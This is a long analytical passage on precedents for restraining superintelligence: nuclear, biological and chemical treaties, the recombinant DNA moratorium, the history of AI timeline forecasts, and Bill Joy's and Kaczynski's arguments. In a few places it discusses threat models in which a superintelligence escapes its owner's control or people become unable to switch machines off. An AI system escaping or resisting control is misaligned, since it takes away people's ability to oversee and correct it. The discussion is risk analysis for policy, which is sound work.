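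North Korea is the only country to have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, left it and built a bomb; India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had built and then joined in 1991. It is hard to say how much credit the treaty deserves for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Kennedy's warning about that spread described what might happen if talks on a test ban failed, and a partial ban followed within months. American protection also gave West Germany and Japan a reason not to build bombs. Still, South Korea and Japan have both stayed in the treaty since North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, which suggests that a treaty can survive a few cheats.

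The disarmament half of the bargain is going badly. SIPRI counts 12,187 warheads worldwide, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range forces, expired in February 2026. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that diplomats gave up on a joint text on 22 May, the third review conference in a row to fail. The main obstacle was a paragraph on Iran's violations, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), while Russia pushed to delete text about North Korea. These disagreements over naming violators will also make it hard for the treaty's members to punish them.

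The nuclear record is also less reassuring as a precedent for superintelligence if a single violation could do more harm. A tenth nuclear state would be dangerous, but the other nine could deter it. A treaty against superintelligence would fail if even one violator succeeded in half a century and the resulting machine gave its owner lasting dominance or escaped its owner's control.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

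President Richard Nixon ended the American germ weapons programme in 1969, before any treaty required it. Germs were unreliable in battle, and a country with nuclear weapons had little need of them. Poorer countries might also have copied the programme cheaply. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Laboratories may still grow dangerous germs for vaccines and other peaceful purposes.

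The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

In 1973 the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian network of laboratories and factories that greatly expanded its older weapons programme. The combined programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and American intelligence suspected the truth but could not prove it. The scale of the programme became clear only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

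Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy head, later recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too, a belief that seems to have eased some consciences. The Americans weren't cheating, but without inspections the Soviet scientists had no good way to find out.

This is the worst known violation of any of these treaties, and critics are right that an unverified promise did not bind a government that wanted to break it. But the violator did not gain the advantage, contrary to the other part of the non-compliance objection. The Soviet Union never used its new weapons in a war, and having them did not prevent its collapse in 1991. The United States had given up its own programme and was no weaker for it. Few people who fear an AI race, however, would expect a secret superintelligence project to matter so little.

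Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Its officials argued that inspectors would miss real violations while exposing the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. This was a reasonable worry about biology, where the same few rooms and fermenters can be used to make medicines or weapons.

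### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war, but countries could still make and store it. Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s and then against its own Kurdish population. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also bans possession and has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

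Members declare their weapons and any civilian factories that handle listed chemicals above set amounts. The strictest limits apply to chemicals with almost no use except as weapons, and the lightest to those that industry makes in bulk. Inspectors watch the weapons being destroyed and make routine visits to the factories. Chemical companies helped design these visits, and the rules let a plant protect its trade secrets, for example by covering equipment unrelated to the inspection.

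Any member can also demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) lists this power among the mechanisms that were crucial in making security agreements effective. That claim is hard to establish, because no member used the power in the convention's first 25 years. Perhaps the threat of inspection deterred violations, or perhaps governments were afraid of accusing another member and finding nothing.

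Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023, 11 years after the final deadline. No other weapons treaty has eliminated so much of what it banned. Bill Joy cited both the biological and chemical conventions as precedents for relinquishment, although their records on cheating are very different.

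Syria stayed outside the Chemical Weapons Convention until 2013. That August, an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and within weeks Syria joined and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but not everything it had. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and a joint team from the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. That autumn Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate.

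Baruch had warned in 1946 that a veto would protect violators in this way. In 2018, OPCW members got around the veto by deciding, by majority vote, to let the organisation itself identify the users of chemical weapons. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. The United States bombed Syrian targets in 2017 and again, with Britain and France, in 2018. None of these measures removed Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, who stayed in power until rebels overthrew him in December 2024. Syria's cheating killed many people, but it gave Syria no advantage over the states that had destroyed their stocks, and none of those states rebuilt their stocks in response.

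### The recombinant DNA moratorium and Asilomar

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists were alarmed, and Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed how to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Any competent laboratory would soon be able to do what Berg had planned.

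In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance that they did not naturally have. The other would put DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses into bacteria. Nobody inspected laboratories, but few groups could do the work then, most of them relied on the same public funders, and a scientist who broke the moratorium could not publish the results without revealing the breach. There is no well-documented case of anyone breaking it.

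The halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975 around 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace the halt with precautions matched to the estimated risk. Riskier work needed better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside them, and the most dangerous experiments were still not to be done. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into guidelines, which bound the researchers it funded but not private companies.

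Researchers began to break the rules once the rules were detailed and there were major results to compete for. In 1977 a team in San Francisco, racing to copy the insulin gene, used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without his university's permission, and lost much of his federal funding.

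Nobody has traced a single case of disease to the kinds of experiment that worried Berg, and the NIH began to relax its guidelines within a few years. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter and later regretted it. Critics of AI rules can fairly call this a false alarm, but the halt lasted only seven months. It cannot have delayed human insulin from altered bacteria by much, since patients were using it by the early 1980s. The scientists had also set a date for deciding what would replace the halt, which made it easier to accept.

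The moratorium worked among people who shared the fear and wanted to publish, but it could not restrain a secret military programme. Soviet scientists attended the Asilomar conference while their government was recruiting geneticists to make germs more dangerous.

### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

By 2015 a new tool called CRISPR had made it much easier to edit genes, including those in human embryos, where changes would pass to later generations. The organisers of an international summit in Washington that December declared it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with edited embryos until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Their chairman, David Baltimore, had also helped to organise Asilomar. This time the scientists had no inspectors and no general funding rule, and countries' laws varied.

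In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5, which HIV uses to enter cells. The edits did not reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people, and simpler ways to prevent infection already existed. Several American scientists had known or suspected what he was planning, but none stopped him or warned the public.

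A third edited baby was born later. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. The court found that they had all forged ethical review documents. China then made it a crime to implant edited human embryos. In Russia the biologist Denis Rebrikov announced similar plans in 2019, but the health ministry called them premature and no births followed.

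He Jiankui broke the rule and gained only notoriety. One reason is that a single state controlled the territory where he worked and punished him. Another is that the harm was limited to three children, whose edits affect nobody else unless they have children. The pressure on the rule may now be commercial. In 2025 an American start-up, Preventive, announced about $30 million in funding for research on embryo editing, though it said it would not rush to trials.

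### The conditions that recur

Five conditions come up repeatedly in explanations of why restraint held or failed. The table gives a rough judgement of each weapons treaty, the Baruch Plan and the DNA moratorium.

| | Few suppliers | Visible facilities | Low military value | Shared fear | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Yes | Mostly | No | Yes | None |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Yes | Mostly | No | Yes | Allies' protection, civilian reactors |
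| Biological Weapons Convention | No | No | Mostly | Yes | Nuclear weapons |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | No | Partly | Mostly | Yes | Nuclear and conventional weapons |
| DNA moratorium | Yes | No | Not at issue | Yes | Weakened bacteria |

Shared fear appears in every row, including those for the plan that failed and the treaty the Soviet Union broke. It may bring governments to negotiate, but it evidently doesn't ensure that they keep their agreements. Zaidi and Dafoe think this fear also depends on circumstances. Officials took the idea of an international atomic monopoly seriously in 1946 because a world war had just ended with the destruction of two cities, and a danger that has not yet killed anyone motivates governments less.

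Cheating is easier to detect when it requires visible facilities, and easier to obstruct when few suppliers sell the equipment. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and the main exporting countries responded by agreeing on common restrictions. They lost some of their control over supply when a single new supplier, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, began selling enrichment equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

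Bans on weapons of low military value are awkward evidence for supporters of AI rules, because they suggest that states give up only what they can do without. In the earlier inequality for deterring a violator, low military value means a small gain from cheating, so even weak inspection may be enough. The nuclear treaty is the main counterexample, though most of its members gave up a weapon they had never had, and the five that already had it kept it. Giving up a weapon before having it may be the more encouraging precedent for superintelligence, which nobody has yet built. The Soviet Union had no bomb in 1946 either, but it was asked to stop when the United States already had one. A ban on superintelligence before anyone builds it would at least avoid that imbalance.

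Substitutes reduce what a party loses by complying. Some countries relied on allies' protection instead of building their own nuclear weapons, and weakened bacteria let Berg's colleagues resume their experiments. For AI, the obvious substitute is a narrower or less capable system that can still diagnose disease or write software. Whether such a system is good enough depends on how much of AI's benefit requires superintelligence.

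### How far AI fits

*Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) notes that atomic bombs are expensive and hard to hide, but expects AI weapons to be cheap and easy to hide. It also argues that there is no political will to create an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The UN Secretary-General had been enthusiastic about such an agency, but the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact did not mention one.

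The largest difference between AI and nuclear technology is probably that AI has many more uses. Nuclear technology has few apart from bombs and electricity, so an inspector in a reactor learns little about the rest of a country's army or economy. West German officials worried in 1967 that inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but only nuclear ones. An inspector with full access to an AI company might see the business of thousands of customers, and perhaps military work.

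Arms control can fail when a technology has both civilian and military uses, as it did with satellites. Between 1978 and 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union tried three times to limit anti-satellite weapons and failed each time, though they agreed on limits for missiles during the same years. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the American space shuttle on the list of banned weapons. Inspections might have settled such questions, but American officials feared what inspectors would learn about other American military and commercial satellites.

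Commercial value is another difficulty. Governments owned the early nuclear industry, but private companies lead in AI, and Zaidi and Dafoe expect them to keep advancing the science whatever governments do. If this means that law cannot stop them, the forecast is too strong, because chemical companies accepted inspection. However, AI developers would be giving up the next version of their main product, whereas the chemical companies gave up products they hardly sold.

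Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that nuclear weapons stop adding much security once a country can retaliate after any attack, so a government with enough bombs can accept a limit on more. They see no obvious point at which this happens with AI, so the temptation to cheat might keep growing.

Supporters of controls reply that software needs hardware. Training the most capable models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. Very few companies can make the best chips, and those companies depend on machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city and are easy to see from space. Frontier AI therefore looks more like uranium enrichment than germ weapons in how few suppliers it has and how visible its facilities are.

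This is a strong reply for the present, but a satellite photograph can show only that a data centre exists, not whether its chips are training a forbidden model or serving ordinary customers. Nuclear inspectors solved a similar problem by going inside enrichment plants, which look much the same whether they supply power stations or bombs. *Governing dual-use technologies* suggests that AI agreements may likewise need access to data centres and code. The draft treaties of 2025 and 2026 deal with how to give that access without exposing everything else. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) expresses doubt that states would accept the expense while AI security remains a fairly low priority for them, but says this could change as the risks become more pressing.

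The hardware also becomes a less useful checkpoint over time, because better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given capability. A violator may eventually manage with a smaller, less conspicuous site. After South Africa dismantled its six bombs, inspectors could account for the uranium. But a finished model is a file, and if someone copied a forbidden one, no inspector could confirm that every copy was gone. Controls on chips and data centres would therefore have to work before the training was finished.

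## 1957 to 2026: forecasts that machines would surpass people

Rules against superintelligence are urgent only if it may arrive soon. Researchers have been predicting for almost seventy years that machines could match or surpass people. The earliest predicted dates passed without such machines, which gives critics a reason to discount later predictions.

### Herbert Simon and the first optimists

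In a talk he gave in 1957, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, announced that machines that think, learn and create already existed. Simon gave the talk alone, but Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) credits it to both him and his colleague Allen Newell. They expected a computer to become world chess champion within ten years, and to write music that critics would take seriously. The chess forecast came true forty years later, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

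Simon's most famous forecast, that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", was wrong. He made it in 1960, though people usually quote it from a 1965 book. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, points out that Simon still expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some problem-solving and face-to-face service. He was predicting what machines would be able to do, not mass replacement of workers.

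Some other reports of early hype are doubtful. In 1970 Life magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level computers within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. Muehlhauser finds that after about 1973 few experts discussed such machines as a medium-term prospect. John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI project in 1963, said in 1977 that such machines would take "five to 500 years".

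### I. J. Good's intelligence explosion

Good's argument of 1965 explains why the first machine to surpass people might matter so much more than earlier inventions.

1. An "ultraintelligent machine" is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, in an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.
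5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Step 3 has a gap, because a machine could be a better designer than any person and still fail to improve on itself. Step 4 also assumes that designers get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find. Suppose the first machine takes 12 months to design its successor, and each later generation takes r times as long as the one before. If r is 0.5, any number of generations fits within 12/(1 − 0.5) = 24 months. If r is 1.25, the fifth generation alone takes 29 months. Good's argument gives no reason to expect one value over the other, and factories and experiments take time however clever the designer is.

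Evidence from 2026 doesn't settle the value of r. The research group Epoch AI reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) that two recent models had failed to invent a training method as good as a new one that humans had developed and the models had not seen. Neither model was yet the kind of machine designer that Good described.

Good nevertheless wanted the machine built, and *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. He had also proposed a kind of rule in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He thought there should eventually be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he expected the two machines to hold a summit and merge. His proposal resembles the Baruch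 Plan's single international owner, but he did not explain how to persuade the two governments to agree.

Overall, his predicted dates moved later. In 1959 he guessed 20 years, within a factor of 1.5. In 1962 he said 1978, and in 1970 he said about 1994, give or take ten years. The argument does not depend on any of these dates.

Some of the danger does not depend on an intelligence explosion. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2014) describes a slower route, in which people hand over more and more decisions to machines until they can no longer replace the machines. It also points out that making some machines safe is not enough if others are dangerous. This is a version of the non-compliance objection, but the paper still lists regulation among the most promising responses.

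### Dates from the price of hardware

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought the early forecasts had failed because computers were far too weak. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power by starting with the retina, because engineers had already imitated some of its work. The retina makes about a million detections of edges and motion ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 100 trillion. Moravec then extended the historical fall in the price of computing and predicted that a $1,000 machine would reach this speed in the 2020s.

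In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recounts how his forecast changed. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could provide enough computing power in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s there was no such programme, and he thought it would take about 20 years. In the mid-1980s he began basing his forecast on computer prices and arrived at 2020 or 2030. He later raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold and cut the target price from $10,000 to $1,000, but the date hardly moved because computer prices were falling faster than he had expected.

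The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge also relied mainly on hardware trends. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Another writer had complained that enthusiasts had been making the same prediction for thirty years, so Vinge gave a range, saying he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He expected many false starts in developing the software even after the hardware was powerful enough.

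Vinge also stated the non-compliance objection in its most absolute form, writing that all advances in automation bring such a competitive advantage that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". The only such laws he mentioned came from fiction. Real treaties have a more mixed record. The Soviet Union, for example, cheated by running a germ weapons programme but gained little from it.

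In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil plotted 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century to try to show that the price trend was older than the computer chip. Speed per dollar doubled every three years until 1950, then every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), Kurzweil predicted that a $1,000 computer would match the brain by around 2020 and that engineers would have largely mastered the software of intelligence by 2029. He admitted that fast hardware would not be enough, and expected the software to come from scanning the brain and copying its methods. In a later interview with Science Friday, he kept 2029 as the date for passing the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for human in conversation, and 2045 for the "singularity".

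Moravec's hardware forecast has done better than Kurzweil's. A graphics card that cost about $700 in 2020 could do roughly 30 trillion operations per second, about a third of Moravec's figure for the brain but less than a five-hundredth of Kurzweil's. But Moravec thought nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person. AI companies now spend far more than that to train a model, because they can then run as many copies as they have chips for. They also built their models by training them on huge amounts of text, without a map of the brain. The price of computing was a useful guide to when progress would speed up, but it gave little indication of which methods would work.

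### Is AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, checked whether forecasters always put AI 15 to 25 years in the future. They used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint of a range. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) fell 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their spread looked much the same.

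Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, but only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan. They explain experts' poor record by noting that experts need quick feedback to become good at a task, and someone who predicts a machine decades ahead gets none.

The sample is less varied than it looks, because many of the forecasts are not independent. In a later version of the collection, Muehlhauser counts 46 of the 65 individual forecasts as coming from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a circle of futurists who knew one another in the 1990s, and the people interviewed for a single series in 2011 and 2012.

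Even so, the clustering is a good reason to give little weight to an unsupported forecast of "twenty years". If people make that forecast about equally often whether AI is near or far, hearing it should not change a listener's estimate. For the same reason, a critic who hears it again cannot conclude that AI is far away. The comparison with failed predictions is also weaker evidence than it seems, because only forecasts with early dates could have failed by 2012, which excludes, for example, a forecast made in 2000 for 2060.

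A new forecast deserves more weight if it includes claims that people can check along the way, as Moravec's did about prices. Short-range forecasts of this kind have a respectable record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast was mostly accurate on tests of AI research skills.

### What surveys of researchers found

Surveying hundreds of researchers avoids relying on people who chose to publish a date. The largest series of surveys asks about "high-level machine intelligence", which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) defines as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This differs from superintelligence because it includes physical work but only requires machines to beat human workers, not far surpass the best human minds.

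| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 | 2040 | 27 |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019 | 296 | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran the first of these surveys and used a lower standard, machines that could do most jobs as well as a typical person. Their respondents may also have favoured early dates. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), 72 of the 170 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, and only 29 were among the 100 most cited authors in AI. The 2019 survey comes from *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which also resurveyed a small group from 2016. Their forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant.

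The forecast in the main series of expert surveys moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two surveys. The experts' forecasts were never very firm if they could change that much in a year.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. The 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automated only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to defend. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that optimists about AI may be more likely to enter the field, and that no expert has a track record of predicting AGI.

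The Forecasting Research Institute started a regular panel of experts in June 2025. Early on, it asked panelists to predict how the panel itself would later judge the pace of progress. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* first reported the answers as ordinary probabilities, and the institute revised it after a reader pointed out the mistake.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives a 60% chance that AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Less than a year later, OpenAI's agents solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). In November 2026 AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Armstrong and Sotala had used as their example of a problem whose solution date nobody could predict, because it needed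 a new insight. The early solutions suggest that the experts expected slower progress, although they don't make the 60% forecast wrong.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that panelists surveyed in April and May 2026 expected AI to have a larger effect by 2040 than they had nine months earlier.

### Forecasts in late 2026

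Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, now expects AGI, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* (October 2026). His co-founder Shane Legg uses a weaker standard, "Minimal AGI", meaning a system that can do the mental work people typically can. Legg put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at over 50%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026), which calls the 65% figure provisional.

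Both work for a company that benefits from excitement about AI, so their confidence is weak evidence on its own. But neither forecast fits the old habit of saying "twenty years". In a 2011 interview, Legg gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, which was then 17 years away and within Armstrong and Sotala's cluster. He has kept almost the same date since, whereas Good moved his later.

Some aggressive forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred, though not by much. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, described AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the same forecasters, estimates that events are moving at 70 to 90% of the predicted speed. At that rate, a milestone expected after 30 months would take 33 to 43 months.

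Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, is the best-known dissenter. He has long argued that large language models cannot reach human-level intelligence however large they become, because they lack a model of the physical world and cannot plan well. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds such "world models". The mathematical proofs of 2026 are evidence against the view that language models can only repeat what people have written, but they are weaker evidence against LeCun's view, because a proof consists of symbols that a computer can check, while much human work is physical and cannot be checked this way.

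AGI would not necessarily be superintelligence either. The gap between them could be months or decades, depending on whether Good's explosion happens.

### Must rules wait for a confident date?

The lead-time argument is that governments cannot wait to start on rules, because rules take years to prepare. Diplomats began negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1980, and it took effect in 1997. If governments will accept no more than a 10% chance that superintelligence arrives before their treaty does, they have to start early enough for the treaty to take effect by the 10% date. In the 2023 survey, that date was 2027 for high-level machine intelligence. The median date, 2047, does not affect the calculation. On this basis, work on a treaty that takes five years should have begun in 2022, and work on one that takes seventeen years, as the Convention did, should have begun in 2010.

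Even a small chance that superintelligence will arrive before rules are ready can justify preparing them, if preparation costs little enough. Preparation is worthwhile if pH is greater than C, where p is that chance, H is the harm that timely rules would prevent, and C is the cost of preparing them. If H is 1,000 times C, a chance above 0.1% is enough. Designing inspections and agreeing on definitions is cheap, so a modest chance justifies it, but halting current research costs much more and requires a higher chance. The lead-time argument therefore supports early negotiations more strongly than an early ban.

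The opposite argument is that rules would be premature. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Stuart Russell replied in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a closer comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe. Russell's comparison describes the companies that say they are trying to build AGI more accurately, because it involves a deliberate plan.

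LeCun made a better comparison than Ng when he likened a proposal to prohibit superintelligence to banning jet engines in 1920. His point is that superintelligence is a long way off and that nobody can write sensible safety rules for a machine before knowing how it works. Engineers learned to make jet airliners safe by building them and investigating the crashes.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, Frank Whittle did not run a jet engine until 1937, so a ban in 1920 would have done almost no harm for years, and governments could have lifted it once they understood the machine. Critics cannot easily claim both that superintelligence is too distant to regulate and that a ban on it would soon deprive people of great benefits, though they can still say that a badly drafted ban would stop useful related work. Second, an airliner crash kills the people on board and leaves a wreck for investigators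 to study, while supporters of early rules fear an accident that leaves nobody to investigate.

Aviation law also came before the jet engine. The Paris Convention of 1919 required aircraft on international flights to have certificates of airworthiness, a principle that worked for jets as well as propellers. When a machine's design changes, rules about who must inspect it can remain usable more easily than rules about its parts.

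The evidence from 2026 has badly weakened the claim that superintelligence is too far off to think about. Experts can still reasonably doubt that it will come within five years, but they can't reasonably treat the possibility as negligible. Rules for an unknown design are still hard to write. If LeCun is right that superintelligence needs a new kind of system, a limit on training compute designed for today's language models might not cover it.

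Short forecasts also weaken the lead-time argument. A treaty that began in 2026 and took as long as the Chemical Weapons Convention would come into force in 2043, long after the dates Hassabis and Legg give. Anyone who believes those dates therefore has a reason to rely less on a comprehensive treaty and to seek rules that governments could adopt within months, even if they are cruder.

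## 2000 to 2016: Bill Joy's call to give up dangerous research, and the replies

In April 2000, Wired magazine published *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy took the forecasts of Moravec and Kurzweil seriously, and concluded that scientists should give up some kinds of research. The replies to his essay contain most of the arguments that critics now use against rules for superintelligence. In 2016 the Luddite Award went to people who had raised a similar alarm about AI, though they were mainly asking for safety research.

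### Why self-replication worried Joy

Joy traced his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar at a conference and heard him predict that people would become robots or merge with them. Joy had assumed that thinking robots were science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record as an inventor.

Joy worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, the attempt to build machines on the scale of molecules. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and secret information, and chemical and biological weapons had usually required large operations. Joy thought the new technologies would require only knowledge, so a small group or even one person could do damage that once only a state could do. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

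A bomb explodes only once, but a germ or machine that copies itself could keep spreading and multiply the damage. If a device and all its copies each made one copy an hour, there would be about 1,000 after ten hours and a trillion after forty, provided they had enough materials. Someone might engineer a plague. Tiny replicators might consume the living world, an outcome that nanotechnologists called "grey goo". Or intelligent robots might build improved copies of themselves and displace people, as Moravec expected. He compared this to northern mammals displacing almost all the southern marsupials after a land bridge joined the Americas.

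Joy expected that by 2030 manufacturers could build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which implies about twenty doublings, or one every 18 months. Until 1999 he had thought progress in chips might stall around 2010, but a physicist persuaded him that electronics made from single molecules would let it continue. He thought an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030, and a breakthrough to "assemblers", machines that build things molecule by molecule, within 20 years. Assemblers had not arrived by 2020, and molecular electronics never replaced silicon. His date for intelligent machines looks much better, and is close to the dates that Hassabis and Legg gave in 2026.

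The claim that knowledge would be enough fits engineered germs better than AI. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, more than one person could hide. The claim applies to AI only after training, when anyone who obtains the finished model can copy it.

### Kaczynski's "New Luddite Challenge"

Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. It quoted a passage headed "The New Luddite Challenge" and named the author, Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", only on the next page. Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people over 17 years and gravely injured a friend of Joy's, the computer scientist David Gelernter. The passage came from a manifesto that two newspapers had published in 1995 in the hope of ending the attacks.

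Kaczynski's argument begins with machines that can do everything better than people.

1. Either people let the machines make all the decisions, or some people keep control of them.
2. If the machines decide, humanity is at their mercy. Nobody need hand over power deliberately, and the machines need not seize it. People rely on machines because the results are better, until the decisions are too complex for any person to make and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide".
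3. If people keep control, a tiny elite runs the large systems and no longer needs anyone else's work. It might exterminate everyone else, persuade them to have fewer children, or look after them like domestic animals.

The passage's argument about dependence is stronger than its argument about the elite. It requires only that people keep making sensible choices to use whatever works best, without any malice, intelligence explosion or machine with goals of its own. The argument about the elite assumes that the machines would have few owners, who would answer to nobody. Moravec, whom Joy also quoted, thought that governments could tax the robot industries and support people comfortably, perhaps for a long time. Nothing in the passage justifies Kaczynski's remedy, the destruction of industrial society.

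Joy used to show the passage to friends and watch their reaction when they discovered that Kaczynski had written it. He thought Kaczynski murderous and criminally insane, and "clearly a Luddite", but added that saying so "does not dismiss his argument". Joy was right that the label does not refute Kaczynski, who really did want to destroy modern technology, so it cannot refute a computer scientist who wants some research to stop. Joy still took care to say that he was not a Luddite himself, and cited his career in chips and software.

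### What relinquishment would involve

Joy considered two alternatives before settling on relinquishment. One was to colonise space, but that would leave most of humanity behind, and the danger might follow the colonists. The other was to build shields. Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology, proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of tiny machines that would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy replied that such a system might attack the biosphere itself. He thought shields against any of these technologies would come too late or be at least as dangerous as what they were meant to stop.

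Joy concluded that the remaining option was to limit the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His model was the American decision to give up germ weapons, followed by the biological and chemical weapons treaties. He did not mention the secret Soviet germ programme, which the Russian president had admitted eight years earlier.

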